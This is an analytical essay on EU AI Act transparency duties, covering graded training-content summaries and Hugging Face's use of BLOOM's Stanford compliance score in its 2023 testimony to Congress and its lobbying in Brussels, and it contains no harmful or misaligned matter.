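Since August 2025, the Act has required providers of new general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) developed a way to grade these summaries. They divided the EU's official template into 242 questions, gave more weight to the important ones, and scored each summary for transparency (whether the information is clear and complete) and usefulness (whether people can find, understand and act on it).

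A search in January 2026 found only five documents to grade. Microsoft had published one of them without labelling it as a summary under the Act. The search found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI.

| Model (developer) | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus (Swiss AI Initiative) | 92.9% (A) | 97.1% (A+) |
| Bielik (SpeakLeash) | 88.0% (B+) | 71.1% (C+) |
| Bria 3.2 (Bria AI) | 87.0% (B+) | 94.7% (A) |
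| SmolLM3 (Hugging Face) | 82.5% (B+) | 86.0% (B+) |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | 33.3% (D) | 24.5% (F) |

Hugging Face's entry was SmolLM3, a small language model with three billion parameters. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3-3B Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) is dated 25 July 2025, one day after the AI Office published the template. Blankvoort and colleagues praised its account of public data sources. The summary lost marks because it lacked a field on synthetic data and its interactive web page was hard to save. These faults were easy to fix, but they left SmolLM3 fourth of five for transparency and third for usefulness.

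The scores are a poor guide to how hard disclosure was for each developer. Hugging Face trained SmolLM3 only on public datasets. Bria AI used only licensed data, and the template requires relatively little detail about that. A company with a mix of scraped, licensed and user data has much more to explain.

More summaries have appeared since. The AI Accountability Lab had assessed 39 by the start of enforcement in August 2026, according to its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*. Its project page, *GPAI Training Transparency*, lists 80 summaries found and 46 models still without one. Maynard, who has collected the published summaries, includes Google, Meta and OpenAI among the companies that now have them.

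Apertus also came first in a wider test, the German public-sector benchmark *MÖVE* (2026), which scored 39 models on 21 questions about the documentation that the Act requires. The larger Apertus model earned 38 of 42 points, and the smaller one came second with 32. Eight models from Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft tied for third place with 31. All ten models have downloadable weights. The Apertus developers designed their models with the AI Act in mind, whereas BigScience released BLOOM in 2022, before Parliament adopted Article 28b.

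## How Hugging Face used the result while seeking changes to the law

In June 2023, Hugging Face told American legislators that BLOOM's score showed how well open AI could do under regulation. Five weeks later, it asked European legislators to narrow the article of the draft Act that imposed many of the duties in the study.

### The testimony in Washington

Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's co-founder and chief executive, testified before the US House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology on 22 June 2023, a week after the study came out. The hearing was about how Congress could support AI in the national interest. Axios's story on the study, published the same day, mentioned the hearing at the top.

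In *Written Testimony of Clement Delangue* (2023), Delangue cited the Stanford study as evidence that open systems "can be more compliant with AI regulation than their closed counterparts". He wrote that "Hugging Face's BigScience" was the only provider to score above 75%, while many, such as AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Anthropic, scored less than 25%. He added that EleutherAI, another open developer, had scored highest on disclosure requirements.

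This is close to what the study found, but every difference favours open developers. BLOOM's 36 points out of 48 are exactly 75 per cent, and Bommasani and colleagues had written "at least 75%". The "many" low scorers were three of the ten, all named by Delangue. EleutherAI earned 19 of the 20 points for data and compute, but so did BLOOM, and most of the other requirements also concerned disclosure. Delangue also wrote of compliance with "the EU AI Act" without saying that it was still a draft.

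More important than the rounding, he left out that closed models did better on deployment and that Bommasani and colleagues urged EU legislators to consider stricter deployment requirements. Such requirements would probably have been hardest on developers who let anyone download their models.

Delangue's general claim was only that open systems "can be" more compliant, and a single open model at the top of the ranking is enough to show that. He also acknowledged that a fully open system can attract malicious actors.

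He went further when he spoke. The transcript, the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), records him listing BLOOM among "many examples of safer AI thanks to openness" and saying that Stanford had assessed it as the model most compliant with the EU AI Act. The study does not support the claim about safety, because it did not test how the models behaved.

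Frank Lucas, the committee's chairman, asked Delangue how Congress could avoid passing rules that stifle innovation. Delangue recommended rules for specific sectors and uses where the risks are greater. He compared AI to software, and thought it was important to regulate the final uses "rather than software in general". Yet he was citing BLOOM's grade under Article 28b, which took the approach he advised Congress against. It placed duties on a model's provider before anyone had put the model to a particular use.

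Later in the hearing, Representative Summer Lee asked how AI could help with environmental injustice. Delangue talked about AI's own carbon emissions, noted that BLOOM's developers had published the model's emissions, and said Congress should encourage more such disclosure. He described BLOOM as a BigScience model that Hugging Face had "participated in", a smaller role than his written testimony implied.

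### The coalition paper

Hugging Face did not make the score a regular part of its lobbying. The company's *Written evidence (LLM0019)* to a House of Lords inquiry, dated 1 September 2023, recommends transparency and "proportional requirements" but does not mention the Stanford study. Hugging Face's list of its policy submissions has only one entry on the AI Act from before Parliament passed it, the coalition paper of July 2023, which does not cite the study either.

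The signatories must have known about the study, since Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face and Peter Cihon of GitHub had both given feedback on it. They made a similar claim without citing its scores, writing in the coalition paper that open collaborations such as EleutherAI and BigScience had produced models "more aligned with the principles that drive the EU AI Act" than those of private companies. They did not explain why they left out the ranking, which would have been awkward to use because a reader could have taken BLOOM's high score as proof that open developers had little to fear from the draft.

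This campaign was already using BLOOM as an example before the study existed. Open Future's *Coalition letter on Open Source AIA* (2024), whose file name is dated 14 April 2023, praised BLOOM as an open collaboration that helped developers understand regulation and devise new forms of governance.

Cihon told VentureBeat that the trilogue had not yet reached the provisions the coalition cared about, so the paper came early enough to matter. Besides changes to Article 28b, the coalition wanted four things:

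- a definition of "AI component", a term Parliament had used without defining it;
- a clear statement that developing open-source components together and sharing them in public repositories does not bring developers under the Act;
- an AI Office that worked with open-source developers;
- a research exemption that allowed limited testing in real-world conditions, because the draft seemed to rule out the public demos that researchers use to find a model's faults.

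The coalition modeled its proposals on the way the EU treats ordinary open-source software. The signatories found a common approach in drafts of two other EU laws, on cybersecurity and product liability. Developers could work on open-source code and give it away without taking on a manufacturer's duties, but a company that built the code into a product had to make sure the product complied.

The comparison between AI models and ordinary software is imperfect, as the signatories partly acknowledged. Someone who has an ordinary program's source code can usually work out why it behaves as it does. To understand an AI model, people also need to know about its training data and how its developers trained and tested it. That is a reason to ask more of a model's developer than of someone who shares code, and the signatories accepted that every foundation model needs documentation.

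### The case against Article 28b

The coalition called the quality management system "the biggest obstacle" in Article 28b. Such a system usually requires a final product, whose purpose determines what standard is good enough, and staff who know both the law and the technology. A typical volunteer project has neither. The draft did soften this duty by letting providers experiment with how they met it.

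The signatories also feared that regulators would read the article's references to independent experts as requiring developers to hire auditors. They argued that this would be expensive and, for many models, unnecessary, since outsiders can examine an open model without the developer's permission. The draft named independent experts only as an example of an appropriate method, so it did not clearly require auditors. Open access also does not guarantee scrutiny, as BLOOM earned 2 out of 4 on testing even though anyone could test it.

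Hugging Face objected to energy logging, arguing that open projects usually train on somebody else's computers and that only the owner can measure the electricity accurately. BLOOM's energy figure was an estimate, but it still earned full marks in the study.

The signatories pointed out that open collaborations often have no formal organisation behind them, so it was unclear who would keep the documentation for the required ten years.

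All four objections rested on the view that Parliament had written the article with commercial services in mind. The coalition paper describes BLOOM and similar models as "first and foremost research artifacts", which other people adapt before using them. A company that sells access to a chatbot has already trained it to follow instructions and may run it for millions of users. The coalition thought developers of research models should not have the same duties as such companies.

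### The coalition's proposal and the graded duties

The coalition proposed two tiers of obligations. All foundation models on the market or in service would have to comply with paragraphs 2a, 2b, 2e and 4 of Article 28b, which cover risk, data governance, technical documentation and the extra rules for generative AI. The remaining obligations would apply only to models that a company deployed commercially or that passed a threshold set by the AI Office.

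Neither the coalition nor the Stanford researchers compared this proposal with the study. The table compares them using the provisions from which Bommasani and colleagues took each requirement. The match is an interpretation, and it is least exact for the requirements from Annex VIII, which lists the information for the EU database. Those requirements count here as part of paragraph 2g, the duty to register, which the coalition left out of its basic tier.

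| Graded requirement | Source in the draft | Coalition's proposal | BLOOM's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data governance | Paragraph 2b | All models | 4 |
| Copyrighted data | Paragraph 4 | All models | 3 |
| Risks and mitigations | Paragraph 2a, Annex VIII | All models | 2 |
| Machine-generated content | Paragraph 4 | All models | 3 |
| Downstream documentation | Paragraph 2e | All models | 4 |
| Data sources | Annex VIII | Commercial or larger models | 4 |
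| Compute | Annex VIII | Commercial or larger models | 4 |
| Energy | Paragraph 2d | Commercial or larger models | 4 |
| Capabilities and limitations | Annex VIII | Commercial or larger models | 3 |
| Evaluations | Paragraph 2c, Annex VIII | Commercial or larger models | 3 |
| Testing | Paragraph 2c, Annex VIII | Commercial or larger models | 2 |
| Member states | Annex VIII | Commercial or larger models | 0 |

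BLOOM earned 16 of the 20 points for duties that the coalition accepted for every model, and 20 of the 28 for duties that it wanted to limit. The coalition was therefore not simply trying to remove the duties on which BLOOM did badly, since those it wanted to limit included disclosing data sources, compute and energy, where BLOOM had full marks. Open developers would still have written down some of this information, because paragraph 2e required technical documentation.

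The Stanford researchers did not grade quality management or ten-year record keeping, the subjects of two of the coalition's four main objections. The coalition wanted to limit both requirements, but it accepted all of paragraph 4, including safeguards against illegal output, which the researchers also did not grade. The safeguards requirement is demanding for an open developer because anyone who downloads a model can try to remove its safeguards.

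However, the basic tier covers only models "put into service or made available on the market", and the coalition also wanted the law to say that sharing a model in a public repository is neither. If legislators had accepted both requests, developers who only uploaded a model for others to download, as BigScience did with BLOOM, might have had no duties under Article 28b.

### Could Hugging Face hold both positions?

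Yacine Jernite, who leads Hugging Face's work on machine learning and society, told VentureBeat that openness does not guarantee responsible development. He said he did not want open developers to be exempt, but that "requirements should not preclude open development". This position is consistent with the two tiers, but less consistent with the request about repositories, which comes close to an exemption.

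BLOOM's score supports an argument against Hugging Face's position. The project earned three-quarters of the points although no law had required BigScience to document anything, so a legislator could fairly ask why an open project needed relief from duties it had largely met by choice.

The coalition's best answer is that the score covers only some of the duties. BLOOM's grades don't measure whether a volunteer group could run a quality management system or keep records for ten years. BLOOM was also an unusual open project because it had a public supercomputer, hundreds of contributors and help from companies, none of which a few students releasing a model could count on.

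This answer works better for small projects than for BLOOM. Introducing Delangue, Lucas said that Hugging Face had raised over 100 million dollars, according to the transcript from the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology. A company with that much money could store BLOOM's documentation for ten years and pay someone to manage quality. If regulators had treated Hugging Face as the provider, the coalition's complaints about a lack of staff and institutions would hardly have applied.

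Hugging Face could say without contradiction that open developers are good at disclosure and that some of the other duties did not suit them. But in Washington Delangue spoke more broadly of compliance with "AI regulation", while the coalition told Brussels that the draft created "insurmountable barriers" for open developers. If those barriers were real, BLOOM could not have complied with all of Article 28b, however well it scored on the twelve requirements.

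### What the final Act gave open developers

The final Act also has tiers. It places extra duties on models with systemic risk and exempts most open-source models from the documentation duties. Bommasani and the other Stanford researchers say in their 2024 account that they talked extensively with EU legislators after the study and published their own ideas for dividing foundation models into tiers as the trilogue neared its end.

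In some ways, the Act was easier on open developers than the coalition's own proposal. The coalition had accepted documentation and risk assessment requirements for all foundation models on the market. The Act requires neither for open-source models without systemic risk. The four general duties in Article 53(1) do not include quality management.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that the exemption lifts the documentation duties in Article 53(1) but not the other two, which are to have a policy for complying with copyright law and to publish a summary of training content. The coalition also failed to keep shared models outside the law, because Recital 97 of the Act lists direct download as a way of placing a model on the market.

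### BLOOM under the final Act

BLOOM almost certainly counts as a general-purpose AI model. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission includes models that can generate language and took more than 10^23 calculations to train. A common estimate for a language model is six calculations for each parameter and each token of training text. BLOOM has 176 billion parameters, and BigScience trained it on about 366 billion tokens:

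6 × 176 billion × 366 billion = about 3.9 × 10^23

That is nearly four times the Commission's figure but only about a twenty-sixth of the 10^25 at which the Act presumes systemic risk.

The Commission had first proposed a lower threshold for general-purpose models. It raised the threshold because several of its examples below 10^23 were research models from academic groups and non-profits, which it did not think were typical of what the Act should cover. The change partly addressed the coalition's argument about research projects, but BLOOM is too large to benefit from it.

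Whether BLOOM qualifies for the open-source exemption is less certain. The European Commission's conditions concern the terms of the licence, the absence of monetisation, and public access to the weights and to information about the model's architecture and use. BLOOM has a good case on the last two, since anyone can download it free of charge and BigScience documented it thoroughly.

BLOOM's licence may not meet Article 53(2) of the Act, which requires a free and open-source licence that allows people to access, use, modify and distribute the model. BLOOM's licence allows all four but forbids 13 kinds of use. On a strict reading, an open-source licence must allow use for any purpose, so BLOOM's does not qualify. A more lenient reader could say that the restrictions rule out a few harmful uses and leave the basic freedoms alone.

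Hugging Face had presented the restrictions in BLOOM's licence as a strength. Delangue told Congress that Responsible AI Licenses could help to enforce a model's intended uses. In its paper, the coalition called BLOOM's licence "open" but admitted that open-source AI had no settled definition. The Commission's guidelines on the matter are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

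Whether the exemption applies makes little difference for BLOOM. Without it, BLOOM's provider would have to prepare the technical documentation, but BigScience had already published much of the required information.

The training summary and the copyright policy are due by August 2027, however the licence question is resolved. BigScience documented its sources in detail, but someone still has to put that information into the official template. The collaboration ended years ago, so Hugging Face is the obvious candidate to do this.

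### Hugging Face and the Act since 2024

After the Act passed, Hugging Face turned to how the EU would apply it. Its list of submissions includes a September 2024 response to the AI Office's consultation on general-purpose AI. It also includes comments, made between November 2024 and March 2025, on all three drafts of the Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act. In May 2025, the company responded to the Commission's request for views on the rules for general-purpose models.

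In December 2024 comments on systemic risk, Hugging Face welcomed the first draft of the code as "an important step" towards transparency, accountability and safe deployment (*EU AI Act*, 2024).

Hugging Face also began to explain the law to the open-source developers it had wanted to protect from its requirements. Bruna Trevelin, Lucie Kaffee and Jernite wrote a guide that became the basis for Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act*. Another guide, *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules*, covers general-purpose models and comes with an interactive tool for checking whether developers count as providers and which articles apply to them.

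The list of submissions runs to March 2026, but its last EU entry is the response from May 2025. All later submissions went to the US government.
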